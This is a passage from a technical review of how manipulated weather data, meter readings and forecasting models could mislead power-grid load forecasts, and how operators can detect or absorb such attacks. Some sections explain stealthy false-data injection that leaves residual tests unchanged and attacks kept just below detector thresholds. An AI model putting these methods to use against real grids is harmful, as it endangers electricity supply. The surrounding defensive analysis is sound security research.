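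Companies with AI could choose from every possible option, while the others were limited to options close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each mix, with between one and twelve AI users of each type. With few AI users, the combined payoff rose slowly and then stayed high. With more, it rose faster, but in a growing number of runs it later fell to a much lower level. This is likely because a rare bad choice from the full list can be a very large change. A plant might drop from 500 MW to zero, and the next company to move may be unable to make up the difference. A plant restricted to small changes might drop only to 480 MW.

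This is weak evidence about real grids. Only one of the four uses of AI that Tapia and colleagues modelled caused the decline. The other three were faster decisions, more reliable communications and a better chance of choosing the best option. In the runs where performance declined, AI gave companies more options without making them better at avoiding bad ones. The same declines occurred in the baseline version, in which every company had the full list of options and none had AI. The researchers based their simulation on a published model that they could not fully reproduce, and it does not include overloaded lines or spreading failures.

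In the working paper's simulation, companies without AI differ from those with it only in having fewer options. RAND's popular account goes further and describes operators without AI struggling to make sense of unexpected moves by those with it. When Tapia and colleagues restricted AI users to small changes too, the runs settled at a stable level, but the combined payoff was lower than in the runs with only a few unrestricted AI users.

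## Can manipulation be detected in time?

An operator can catch crude manipulation of a load forecast before committing plants, mainly by authenticating the data and comparing independent sources. An attacker who alters one forecast by no more than its usual error will probably get past these checks. Comparing forecasts with actual demand is a better way to find small changes if the attacker repeats them, but it can only be done after the operator has acted on the first false forecast.

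PJM usually has to detect manipulation before the commitment run at 14:15 on the day before operation, though a later alarm can still help if the additional plants needed have time to start.

### Authenticating the data

A digital signature lets a utility check that a weather file came from its supplier and has not changed since. The supplier uses a secret key to calculate a code from the file's contents, and the utility verifies the code with a matching public key. If someone changes one temperature from 41 °F to 38 °F, the verification fails. A signed timestamp also lets the utility reject last week's genuine file if an attacker resends it.

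Checking a digital signature takes a fraction of a second, so it can be done before unit commitment. The check would block an attacker who alters weather data on the way to the forecasting server. But many load forecasts use public weather data, which *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* identifies as the weak point, and a public source might not sign its files.

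A signature shows who sent the data, not whether the data is true. It doesn't detect false satellite readings that distort the weather forecast before the supplier signs it, or changes made on the utility's own server after the signature is checked. An attacker who takes over a forecast supplier might also be able to sign false forecasts with the genuine key. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major US load forecasting company.

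The utility also needs a plan for files that fail the check. If it discards them and has no other source, an attacker can cut off its weather data by corrupting a single character.

### Comparing weather sources

A second supplier provides a backup temperature forecast, which can also expose a false one. Comparing the two forecasts hour by hour catches large changes, but the test has to allow for ordinary differences of a degree or two. An attacker can pass the test by keeping the false forecast within that margin in all 24 hours.

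A utility can detect more by comparing the feeds in megawatts, which means running its load model once with each supplier's temperatures and measuring the gap between the two forecasts. In the earlier example with 24 hourly temperatures, the attacker's pattern of 1 °F changes moved the forecast by 360 MW, while a feed that was 1 °F too warm all day moved it by 120 MW. A utility that investigated gaps above 250 MW would catch the attack and ignore the ordinary disagreement between suppliers.

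The utility can make both comparisons before unit commitment if both feeds arrive by then. It can also check the first few hours of a forecast against thermometer readings, but this would not detect an attacker who alters only the temperatures forecast for tomorrow evening.

The comparison fails if both suppliers rely on the same false data. With only two feeds, a large gap shows that at least one is wrong but not which. A third feed can help identify the wrong one.

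### The residual test for grid measurements

Operators already make a similar comparison with live grid measurements. The software that estimates the grid's present state uses more meters than it strictly needs, so it can check whether the readings fit together. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the standard test for the simplified DC model, which starts from

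z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state of the grid and e is the meters' errors. The matrix H represents the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

The left side, called the residual, is the mismatch between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. The threshold τ depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

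Suppose two lines carry 100 MW and 200 MW into a town, and a third meter measures the total, 300 MW. If an attacker raises the first reading to 130 MW, the best fit is 120, 190 and 310 MW, which differs from every reading by 10 MW. With a standard error of 5 MW per meter, each mismatch is 2 standard errors, and the three squares add up to 12. This exceeds the threshold of about 6.6 for a 1% false-alarm rate, so the test raises an alarm.

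If the attacker also raises the total to 330 MW, all three readings are consistent with each other. The residual is then zero, and the software overestimates the town's power use by 30 MW.

Liu and colleagues proved that this works on any grid in the DC model. If the attacker adds changes of the form Hc to the readings, for any list of numbers c, the estimate moves by exactly c and the residual stays the same:

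(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

Lowering the threshold therefore doesn't help, because the test gives the same result with or without the attack.

Such an attack requires knowing the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and altering several readings at protected substations or on their way to the control centre. But in simulations of a 300-bus network with 1,122 meters, falsifying one chosen part of the estimate required altering only 10 meters in most cases. Securing a few well-chosen meters can prevent such attacks. In the town example, an attacker who can't alter two of the three meters can change only the third, and a large change to one meter triggers the alarm.

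Xiao and Weng (2026) argue in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that the attacker may not need to know H. They extend the analysis to the full AC model, where a residual test in effect measures how far the readings are from the nearest physically possible set. False readings close to a possible set look normal, however the attacker found them. They describe a way to construct such readings from past measurements and the general form of the power flow equations, without details of the particular grid. The same limit applies to neural networks that only learn which readings are consistent with one another.

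A detector that also learns from examples of attacks may do better. In *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection*, Elnour, Saleh and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise three kinds of false data, including load redistribution, and penalised it during training for breaking the AC power flow equations. The detector's average F1 score was 93% on seven simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses. This score combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

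The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives an average of 0.3% but its main text gives 2%. A detector run every five minutes would produce about one false alarm a day at the lower rate and about six at the higher one. Elnour and colleagues also note that attackers typically keep load changes within 20%, because larger ones are easy to detect. The 50% changes that Verma and colleagues allowed would therefore be more likely to be detected.

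Residual tests run before each dispatch, so they can detect false meter readings in time. They don't protect against a false temperature forecast for the next day, because the forecast never passes through them.

### Testing inputs against history

A utility can check a weather feed or meter data against its own records. The simplest test flags values outside their usual range, such as a July temperature of 20 °F in Texas. This test misses unusual combinations of values that are each within their usual range.

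An autoencoder can catch some of these combinations. It is a neural network that compresses data into a few numbers and then rebuilds the data from them. Because it is trained on genuine data, it rebuilds familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large gap between the original and the rebuilt version is a warning. For example, if temperatures zigzag by a degree from hour to hour, an autoencoder trained on real weather would tend to return a smoother curve.

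Zhou and colleagues, at Vanderbilt University, used an autoencoder to detect and repair false data. They simulated a local network of 109 customers with smart meters, and used an LSTM to forecast the next hour's total load from the previous 24 hours of readings and temperatures. The attacker controlled 10% to 50% of the meters, could change each reading by up to 20%, and knew both the forecasting model and the detector.

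The repair system works like this:

1. It hides a random 5% of the readings, and the autoencoder rebuilds the full set from the rest.
2. It flags meters whose readings differ too much from the rebuilt values, and replaces those readings with estimates.
3. It repeats this up to 80 times. The random hiding makes it hard for an attacker to prepare readings that pass every round.
4. It runs three versions with different sensitivities and takes a weighted average of their forecasts. When the latest error is large and growing, it adds 0.10 to the weight of the version that did best and takes 0.05 from each of the others.

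The table gives the mean squared error of the forecasts after 80 rounds. Without an attack or repair, the error was 0.126.

| Meters under attack | No repair | Repair with fixed sensitivity | Repair with adjusted sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.173 | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| 20% | 0.311 | 0.143 | 0.149 |
| 30% | 0.538 | 0.232 | 0.188 |
| 40% | 0.921 | 0.523 | 0.301 |
| 50% | 1.329 | 0.862 | 0.500 |

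Squaring the errors exaggerates the differences. After square roots are taken, the typical error was 2.7 times normal under the attack on 40% of the meters, and the adjusted repair reduced it to about 1.5 times normal. Adjusting the sensitivity worked better than a fixed setting against large attacks but slightly worse against small ones.

The wrong settings can make repair useless or harmful. When the system hid 20% of the readings and ran 40 rounds, adjusted repair against the 40% attack left an error of 0.994, higher than with no repair. Zhou and colleagues don't report how the repair affects forecasts when nobody has tampered with the data, which would be the case on almost every day.

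The repair happens before each forecast, so it can act in time. The adjustment in the fourth step is slower because it requires the actual demand. That figure was available an hour later in this hourly test, but for a day-ahead forecast it would not be available until the next day.

Other researchers build the autoencoder into the forecasting model itself. Moradzadeh, Mohammadpourfard and colleagues did this in *Electric load forecasting under False Data Injection Attacks using deep learning* (2022), using data from the local grid in Tabriz, Iran. They report that their model was more accurate than the alternatives they tested, both with ordinary noise and under a stealthy attack.

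### Attacks that stay below the threshold

An attacker who knows a detector's threshold can stop just short of it. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, measured how much damage such an attacker can do. Their forecaster, Spacetime, is a deep state-space model, which keeps a running summary of past data and updates it at each time step, largely by linear rules. The simulated attacker makes small changes to the input, each chosen to increase the forecast error, and stops when the next change would set off the alarm.

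The main experiment used hourly electricity consumption data from 2012 to 2014. The data covered 321 customers, but the model forecast the demand of only one, 12 hours ahead, with a mean absolute percentage error of 6.53%. Anand and Pappas compared two detectors. The first was an autoencoder, with a threshold that gave four or five false alarms a month. The second raised an alarm when the forecast error was too large, and gave two or three false alarms a year.

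After extra training on attacked data for each detector, the forecaster's average error on clean data was about 46 kW in both cases. Under attack, it rose to 225 kW with the autoencoder and 108 kW with the error-size detector. The paper doesn't report the original forecaster's error under attack on this data, so these figures don't show how much the extra training helped.

Anand and Pappas nevertheless conclude that the autoencoder gives better protection, because the attacker caused less error for each unit of change to the input (0.35 against 0.46). The total error an attacker can cause undetected seems more important for a grid operator. On that measure the autoencoder did worse, even though it raised around 20 times as many false alarms.

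The other three datasets aren't about electricity. The table gives average errors for the original forecaster, each in the units of its own data.

| Data | No attack | Attack under autoencoder | Attack under error-size detector | Same detector, attacker without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.261 |
| River flow | 10.6 | 12.1 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

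The damage ranged from almost none for births to nearly six times the normal error for traffic. One river-flow error is lower under attack than without it, which suggests that the columns don't all come from the same test samples.

The last column shows the simplest attack, which did the most damage. The attacker scales the whole input up or down without using the forecasting model. If the model is accurate and roughly linear, raising every past reading by 10% raises the forecast by about 10%. Suppose actual demand is 2,000 kW and the detector allows an error of 400 kW. The attacker can then raise the readings by almost 20% without causing an alarm. But this calculation uses the actual demand for the forecast period, which a real attacker could only estimate in advance.

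A utility could test its own detector in this way before relying on it. *Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability of Deep Learning* (Neema, Volgyesi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built for such trials, which combines tools for designing neural networks with a simulator of local grids.

### Comparing forecasts from independent models

Comparing the forecasts of several load models can reveal problems that no input test would find, such as altered coefficients or a model trained on poisoned records. The operator can make this comparison before committing generating units, as long as all the forecasts are ready.

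Comparing two models' forecasts is a less sensitive test for manipulation when the models' ordinary errors are weakly correlated. Suppose each model's errors have a standard deviation of 158 MW, and an attacker lowers one forecast by 250 MW. If the errors are uncorrelated, the gap between the forecasts normally has a standard deviation of about 223 MW, and the attack is hard to see. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both models use the same weather forecast, the standard deviation falls to 100 MW and the attack is easier to see. But false temperatures in that shared weather forecast would distort both models' forecasts and might leave no gap between them.

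An operator can compare forecasts from different models using the same weather data to expose a corrupted model, and forecasts from the same model using different weather feeds to expose a corrupted feed. A simple forecast based only on recent demand and the calendar is also useful because false temperatures can't affect it, although it is less accurate.

A model that predicts a range can provide a similar warning. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) describes this for electricity prices. If a model gives a likely range of $40 to $60 and the price comes out at $95, the inputs are worth checking. But a plant failure or a storm may also cause such a gap, and ERCOT's planned tool for finding price anomalies faces the same difficulty.

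### Tracking errors after the event

Once actual demand is known, the operator can measure the forecast error. The recurrent network in the Swiss experiment had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 1.58%, or about 126 MW on a load of 8,000 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation (σ) is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, or 158 MW.

A common rule is to investigate forecast errors larger than 3σ, here 474 MW. An attack that lowers the forecast by 250 MW, or about 1.6σ, goes undetected under this rule about 92% of the time, because the ordinary error is usually too small to bring the total to 474 MW.

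A cumulative test adds up smaller errors over several days:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − 125)

Here e(t) is actual demand minus the forecast on day t, in megawatts. Subtracting 125 MW each day stops ordinary errors from building up. The test raises an alarm when S passes 500 MW. If the forecast is 250 MW too low every day, S grows by an average of 125 MW a day and passes the limit on about the fifth day. The 3σ test would take 13 days on average to detect the same attack. If errors on different days are unrelated, each test raises a false alarm only about once every two years.

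Forecast errors often persist for days without any attack. PJM's weather forecasts were too cold all week during Fern, and a version of the test that looks for high forecasts could have raised a false alarm. The test also misses an attacker who strikes once, or who lowers the forecast on one day and raises it on the next. It is poorly suited to detecting poisoned records that affect forecasts only on the hottest days of the year, because there may be too few such days for the errors to add up.

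Rerunning the model with the temperatures that actually occurred can help find the cause of an error. Suppose the forecast was 7,750 MW and demand was 8,000 MW. If the rerun gives 7,990 MW, the error came from the weather feed. If it still gives 7,750 MW, the fault is probably in the model, its training data or another input. The result doesn't prove that anyone acted deliberately, and it comes too late for the first day's commitment, but the operator can use it to decide what to check before the next one.

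### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. Let p be the share of forecasts that someone has manipulated, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine forecasts that it wrongly flags. The chance that an alarm is right is

s·p / [s·p + f·(1 − p)]

Suppose an operator tests one forecast a day and an attacker manipulates one a year. If the test detects 95% of manipulated forecasts and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones, the operator can expect 0.95 correct alarms and 364 × 0.02 = 7.28 false ones a year. An alarm is therefore right about 11.5% of the time. If attacks happen once every ten years instead, the figure is 1.3%.

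Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few attacks. Lowering f from 2% to 0.3%, the lower of the two rates that Elnour and colleagues report, would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 11.5% to about 47%. Raising s from 95% to 100% with f still at 2% would raise that share only to 12.1%.

A second test can also help. If the operator acts only when two such tests both raise an alarm, the alarm is correct about 86% of the time, and the pair still catches 90% of attacks. But this assumes that the tests' errors are unrelated, and a record cold snap could easily trigger false alarms in both.

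The right response to an alarm depends on the consequences of a false one. Operators can manage about eight alarms a year if each leads them to call the weather supplier and rerun the load model with a second feed. Switching automatically to a less accurate backup would make the forecast worse on about seven days a year when there was no manipulation, often days of unusual weather.

### Would operators notice?

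Liu and colleagues suggest that experienced operators may be able to spot the anomalies that false measurements cause. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. No published experiment seems to have measured whether control-room staff would notice a manipulated load forecast, so the best evidence comes from other industries.

People tend to rely too much on automated advice, a problem known as automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert them to an event, students who had it missed more events than students who worked without it. Some followed the aid's wrong instructions even though other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

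Experience reduces people's tendency to follow wrong automated suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

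Errors could be harder for a grid forecaster to notice than for a radiologist, because tomorrow's demand can't be observed yet. A radiologist has the scan, which contains much of the evidence needed to reject a bad suggestion, while a forecaster can only compare one prediction with others. But the forecaster sees the actual demand a day later and has many chances to learn what a normal error looks like, which could make unusual errors easier to notice.

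Operators are much more likely to notice the error on the day, when measured demand moves away from the forecast. But they may correct the load figure by hand, as they do for ordinary errors, without suspecting an attack.

More automation could make such errors harder to recognise. CIGRE warns that when human oversight is reduced, people can understand less about how AI-driven results affect operations. Staff may also stop investigating alarms if they find that seven out of eight are false.

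Grid operators could directly measure whether staff detect manipulated forecasts in time, because they already train them on simulators. An instructor could lower some of the forecasts in an exercise by 250 MW and others by 500 MW, and record who notices, how long they take and whether they would still have time to start another plant.

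## Can the damage be limited without detecting the manipulation?

An operator can limit the effect of a manipulated forecast without detecting the manipulation. The operator can use a model that is less sensitive to changes in its inputs, combine forecasts so that one false forecast has little influence, and keep spare capacity to cover the remaining error. Each of these measures reduces accuracy or costs money on days without an attack. Some come with a mathematical proof, but it covers only the input changes that the operator assumed in advance.

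### Training on tampered data

Adversarial training teaches a model to forecast correctly from altered inputs. In its full form, it solves

minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ: (f(x + δ, θ) − L)² ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

θ stands for the model's coefficients, x for the genuine inputs and L for the demand that followed. The inner part searches for the change δ that damages the current model most. The outer part adjusts the coefficients to reduce that damage. Training repeats both steps many times.

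Tang and colleagues tried a version that needs less computation, using load data from a 2012 forecasting competition. Their neural network read the past week's 168 hourly loads and forecast the next day's average load. They altered the training data once, in simple ways such as multiplying some of the loads by a constant, instead of searching for the worst change in every round. The table gives the error on clean data after they added examples in which the most recent loads were twice their true value.

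| Hours of load doubled | MAPE without an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 4 | 13.0% |
| 6 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 24.6% |

Tang and colleagues accepted only settings that kept this error below 10%. With those settings, the network did better than an ordinary one under strong attacks, including types it had not been trained on, but slightly worse under weak attacks or none. On a load of 8,000 MW, raising the error from 7.6% to 9.8% adds about 175 MW to the average error every day, which is a large loss of accuracy if attacks are rare. Tang and colleagues suggest using the robust model only when a detector raises an alarm, but the protection then depends on detection again.

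The simulated attacks were also crude. Some doubled the recorded loads or cut them by 60%, and none was designed to exploit the particular model's weaknesses. The network didn't use temperature data, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about false weather data.

Wind power forecasts are a harder test. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) used the full form of adversarial training on two kinds of model, one for individual wind farms and one for all of Germany. The attacker could change each wind speed by at most about 0.5 metres per second. The table shows root mean square errors as a percentage of installed capacity. This measure gives extra weight to large misses.

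| Model | Training | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ordinary | 5.24% | 46.18% |
| Germany | Adversarial | 6.22% | 7.77% |
| Single wind farms | Ordinary | 12.90% | 15.30% |
| Single wind farms | Adversarial | 13.24% | 14.99% |

Germany had 63.9 GW of wind capacity in 2021. At that capacity, adversarial training would cut the forecast error under attack from about 29.5 GW to 5 GW and add about 0.6 GW to the error when there is no attack. This trade-off is much better than the one in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

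The German model was probably so vulnerable because it has so many inputs. For each hour it forecasts, it uses wind maps of 100 by 85 points for five successive hours, or 42,500 wind speeds, so an attacker can combine a very large number of small effects. The wind farm model uses only a short series for one place. A real change in wind speed of 0.5 metres per second would alter the output of Heinrich and colleagues' reference turbine by at most 10% of capacity.

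Random changes of the same size barely affected the German model, whose error was 5.22%. A test with random noise can therefore make a vulnerable model look safe. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) reports such a test on a California load model, where random temperature errors of about 2 °C (3.6 °F) worsened performance by less than 10%. This is evidence about ordinary weather errors, but it doesn't show what deliberately chosen errors of the same size would do.

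Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on clean data. In Anand and Pappas's experiment on one customer's electricity use, it lowered the average error without an attack from 48 kW to about 46 kW. They attribute this to less overfitting, meaning the model had learned fewer accidental patterns from its training data. On their three datasets from outside the power industry, adversarial training reduced the error under attack by only 3% to 16%.

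The method can't guarantee a limit on the damage, because the inner search can miss the worst change. If the worst change would move a forecast by 400 MW but the search finds one that moves it by 250 MW, the model is trained against the smaller change. Brau and colleagues note that many defences of this kind looked effective until someone attacked them with a better search. Heinrich and colleagues tested their models with the same attack method and budget as in training, so a different attacker might do more damage.

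Some utilities may be unable to use adversarial training because they can't change their forecasting model's coefficients. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) study large pre-trained models with this restriction in *Detect, Repair and Audit*. They write that adversarial training can also take a lot of computation for such models and can fit them too closely to known attacks.

### Proving how far a forecast can move

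A certified bound uses a proof, rather than a search, to establish how far the forecast can move. If a model has a Lipschitz constant of K megawatts per degree Fahrenheit, and no temperature is off by more than ε degrees, its forecast can't move by more than K · ε. In the earlier example with 24 hourly temperatures, each 1 °F change moved the forecast by 15 MW, up or down. If none of those sensitivities can ever exceed 15 MW, K is 24 × 15 = 360 MW per °F. An attacker can then move the forecast by at most 360 MW with changes of up to 1 °F, or 720 MW with changes of up to 2 °F. For an ordinary neural network, the same sum gives only an estimate.

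Designers get a known K by controlling each layer of the network. A layer with a constant of 2 at most doubles a change, so three successive layers with constants of 2, 3 and 1.5 together multiply it by at most 9. Brau and colleagues explain that applying this rule to an ordinary network after training gives a needlessly large K. Designers therefore limit each layer from the start, often to a constant of 1, and train the network within those limits. Converting the scaled inputs and outputs back into degrees and megawatts gives K in the units an operator needs.

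Interval bound propagation gives a separate bound for each day's inputs. It replaces each input with a range and calculates the lowest and highest values that every step of the model could produce. Take a small model in which demand rises when people use air conditioning or heating:

forecast = 5,000 + 50 · max(0, T − 65) + 30 · max(0, 65 − T)

If the temperature feed gives 80 °F and could be wrong by up to 2 °F, T lies between 78 and 82. The cooling term is then between 650 and 850 MW and the heating term is zero, so the exact range of possible forecasts is 5,650 to 5,850 MW.

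At 65 °F, the method is less precise. T now lies between 63 and 67, so the cooling term is between 0 and 100 MW and the heating term between 0 and 60 MW. Adding them gives a range of 5,000 to 5,160 MW, although the forecast can't exceed 5,100 MW, because people don't need heating and cooling at the same temperature. In a large network, these overestimates build up from layer to layer. Cullen and colleagues write that the method usually needs special training to keep the ranges narrow, and that it takes too much time and memory to be practical for complex models.

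Another approach, randomised smoothing, runs the model many times on copies of the input with random noise added and combines the results, so that a small change in the input can't change the combined output sharply. It works with almost any existing model, but it needs many runs, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) applied it to forecasts that give probabilities, and described the formal treatment of such forecasts' robustness as "still only at its beginning".

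Power engineers have also begun to study certification for other models. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) uses certification in decisions that help generators stay synchronized after a disturbance.

### The average and the median

An operator with several load models can limit the influence of any one of them by changing how it combines their forecasts. Suppose seven models give these forecasts for 18:00 tomorrow, in megawatts:

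9,900, 9,940, 9,970, 10,000, 10,030, 10,060 and 10,100

The average and the median, or middle value, are both 10,000 MW. An attacker corrupts the sixth model and lowers its forecast by 700 MW, to 9,360 MW. The average falls by 100 MW, to 9,900 MW, while the median falls by only 30 MW, to 9,970 MW. If the attacker lowers the forecast by 7,000 MW instead, the average falls by 1,000 MW and the median is still 9,970 MW.

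The median of seven forecasts stays within the range of the honest ones as long as the attacker controls no more than three. In the worst case here, the attacker lowers the three highest forecasts and the median becomes 9,900 MW, the lowest of the original seven. An attacker who controls four models can set the median to any value. A large enough error in just one model can move an equally weighted average, such as the one ERCOT uses for its battery forecast, by any amount.

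On ordinary days, the median is less accurate than the average. Its typical error is about 21% larger if the seven models' errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The difference is smaller when the models share most of their errors, as they do when all of them misjudge the same cold front. A compromise is to drop the highest and lowest forecasts and average the other five, which gives 9,968 MW in the example with the 700 MW attack.

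Taking the median also suppresses a correct forecast when only one model makes it. If six models miss an approaching cold front and the seventh correctly forecasts 10,600 MW, the median hardly changes, so a forecaster should still see all seven numbers.

Using seven models protects against the corruption of one model, but not against the corruption of a weather feed they all share. If false temperatures lower every forecast by 300 MW, the average and the median also fall by 300 MW.

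An operator with three independent weather feeds can also use the median against false temperatures, but should first run the load model on each feed and then take the median of the three forecasts. Suppose feeds A and B are honest, B is 1 °F warmer than A in every hour, and an attacker controls the third. In the 24-temperature example, increasing any of sixteen temperatures raises the forecast and increasing any of the other eight lowers it, so B's forecast is 120 MW higher than A's. The median forecast must lie between those two. If the operator instead takes the median temperature for each hour, the attacker can choose A's value in some hours and B's in others, and can move the forecast anywhere from 120 MW below A's to 240 MW above it, a range of 360 MW instead of 120 MW.

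An operator could also make its system harder to predict. For detectors of false grid measurements, Zografopoulos and colleagues recommend a moving-target defence, which keeps changing the system so that an attack prepared for one version fails against the next. A forecaster could similarly vary its models. But Chen's experiment with a substitute model showed that temperatures chosen to mislead one load model can mislead another trained on the same data, so switching among similar models may offer little protection.

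### Scheduling for more than one forecast

Ordinary unit commitment finds the cheapest set of plants for one forecast. Robust unit commitment finds the set that costs least in the worst case within a range of possible net loads:

minimise over u: S(u) + max over N: min over p, s: [ C(p) + V · s ]

subject to the plant and line limits, with

- N(t) = N̂(t) + d(t) · z(t), where z(t) is between 0 and 1
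- Σ z(t) ≤ Γ

The operator chooses which plants to switch on (u), the worst net load in the range then occurs, and the operator dispatches the running plants as cheaply as possible. S, C and V are the start-up cost, the running cost and the cost of disconnecting a customer, as in the first section. d(t) is the largest shortfall in the forecast that the operator plans for in hour t, and the uncertainty budget Γ limits how many hours can have the full shortfall. With d at 360 MW and Γ at 6, the operator prepares for net load to be 360 MW above forecast in six hours, or 180 MW above in twelve.

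In the earlier three-plant example, an attacker lowered the forecast from 1,000 MW to 870 MW and the operator left plant C off. If the operator plans for demand up to 130 MW above forecast, it needs at least 1,000 MW of capacity, so it switches C on and nobody loses power when demand reaches 1,000 MW. Whenever a forecast of around 870 MW is genuine, running C displaces 80 MW of cheaper output, which costs the operator an extra $1,200 an hour plus C's start-up cost.

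A certified bound gives the operator a value for d(t), but Γ is harder to choose. Ordinary errors rarely reach their maximum in all 24 hours, so operators can save money by choosing a small Γ. However, a single false weather feed can distort every hour together, and protecting against that may require a Γ of 24. A Γ of 24 can be too cautious, because the false temperatures that lower the 18:00 forecast most may not be the ones that lower the 8:00 forecast most.

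Robust scheduling can also prepare the grid for steep rises in demand, which an attacker could hide by flattening the forecast peak. *Robust Continuous-Time Generation Scheduling under Power Demand Uncertainty* (2025) treats demand as a continuous curve with a limit on how fast it can rise or fall. To make the problem solvable, it plans for a somewhat larger set of curves than could occur and considers only simple rules for adjusting the plants. Both simplifications are likely to raise the cost of the schedule.

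A simpler safeguard is to limit how far the schedule can depart from a reference forecast that an attacker can't easily influence. Suppose a forecast based only on recent demand and the calendar gives 8,000 MW, and the operator decides always to commit enough generation to meet at least 400 MW less than that, or 7,600 MW. If the main model forecasts 7,300 MW, the operator still commits enough for 7,600 MW. On a mild day when 7,300 MW is correct, the extra 300 MW wastes some money.

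The floor protects least in extreme weather. If a freeze will push demand to 9,500 MW, the calendar forecast may still be 8,000 MW, and an attacker could lower the main forecast by 1,900 MW before reaching the floor. A reference forecast that includes temperatures from a separate supplier would follow the freeze better, but it would also need protection.

### The price of 360 MW of reserve

An operator that knows the proved maximum forecast shift can hold that much extra reserve instead of solving the full robust optimization problem. Reserve prices vary by market and hour, so the table uses assumed prices to show the annual cost of holding another 360 MW.

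| Assumed price for each MW held for one hour | Held in all hours | Held for four hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3.2 million | $0.5 million |
| $5 | $15.8 million | $2.6 million |
| $20 | $63.1 million | $10.5 million |

Suppose the reserve would prevent a two-hour disconnection of 360 MW, and the operator values each undelivered megawatt-hour at $10,000. Preventing the disconnection is then worth $7.2 million. At $5 per megawatt per hour, holding the reserve only in the four riskiest hours of each day pays for itself if it prevents at least one such event every 2.7 years. Holding it around the clock would have to prevent more than two a year to break even, which is hard to justify for a threat known mainly from simulations.

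The true extra cost may be lower because the same reserve covers ordinary errors and plant failures. An operator that already has a margin like PJM's 23% during Elliott may need no additional plants that day. The cost could be higher because buying more reserve can raise its price, and reserve doesn't help if the power lines that would carry it to where it's needed are full.

Instead of buying reserve, an operator can reduce K or ε. Averaging two independent temperature feeds, for example, would halve the extra reserve to 180 MW. A less sensitive model could do the same, but its ordinary errors may be larger. An operator that holds three standard deviations of ordinary error plus the proved shift needs 834 MW if the standard deviation is 158 MW and the shift is 360 MW. A new model that halves the shift to 180 MW would reduce this total only if its standard deviation stayed below 218 MW.

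### Prediction intervals that allow for an attack

An operator can also size its reserve from a prediction interval, a range that should contain actual demand most of the time. Conformal prediction builds such intervals from a model's past errors, without assuming they follow a bell curve. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and its weakness under attack.

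Suppose a utility has 99 past forecast errors from days that it didn't use for training, and wants an interval that covers demand at least 90% of the time. It ignores the signs of the errors, sorts them by size and takes the 90th smallest, since (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. If that error is 250 MW, a forecast of 8,000 MW gives an interval of 7,750 to 8,250 MW.

The guarantee requires the new day to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that their order in time makes no difference. It also applies only to average coverage over all days. Intervals can cover demand on 91% of 355 ordinary days but only 50% of ten extreme ones, and still average about 90% coverage for the year.

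An attack breaks the guarantee because the manipulated forecast no longer resembles the forecasts used to set the interval. If the ordinary errors in the example follow a bell curve and an attacker lowers the forecast by 360 MW, the chance that the interval contains actual demand falls from 90% to about 23%. The interval is still 500 MW wide, so a dispatcher who looks only at its width would not notice the attack.

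A certified bound can restore the guarantee. If f(x) is the forecast from genuine inputs and f(x′) the forecast from altered ones, then

|L − f(x′)| ≤ |L − f(x)| + K · ε

The error under attack can't exceed the ordinary error plus the proved shift. Widening the interval by 360 MW on each side, to plus or minus 610 MW, therefore keeps at least 90% coverage for any attack within the budget. However, the interval is then almost two and a half times as wide every day.

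Massena and colleagues also show how to keep the original interval and calculate how much coverage an attack could remove. If the proved limit on the shift is only 100 MW, the utility counts the past errors below 150 MW, since those would stay within 250 MW even after the worst shift. With the same bell curve, errors are below 150 MW on about 68% of days. A formal guarantee based on a limited sample would be slightly lower.

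They tested these intervals on image classification, so we don't yet know how useful they are for load forecasting. They also found a subtle mathematical mistake in an influential earlier guarantee, and a later paper had repeated that mistake. A utility should therefore have independent experts check a proof before reducing other protection.

### Guarantees for learned optimisers

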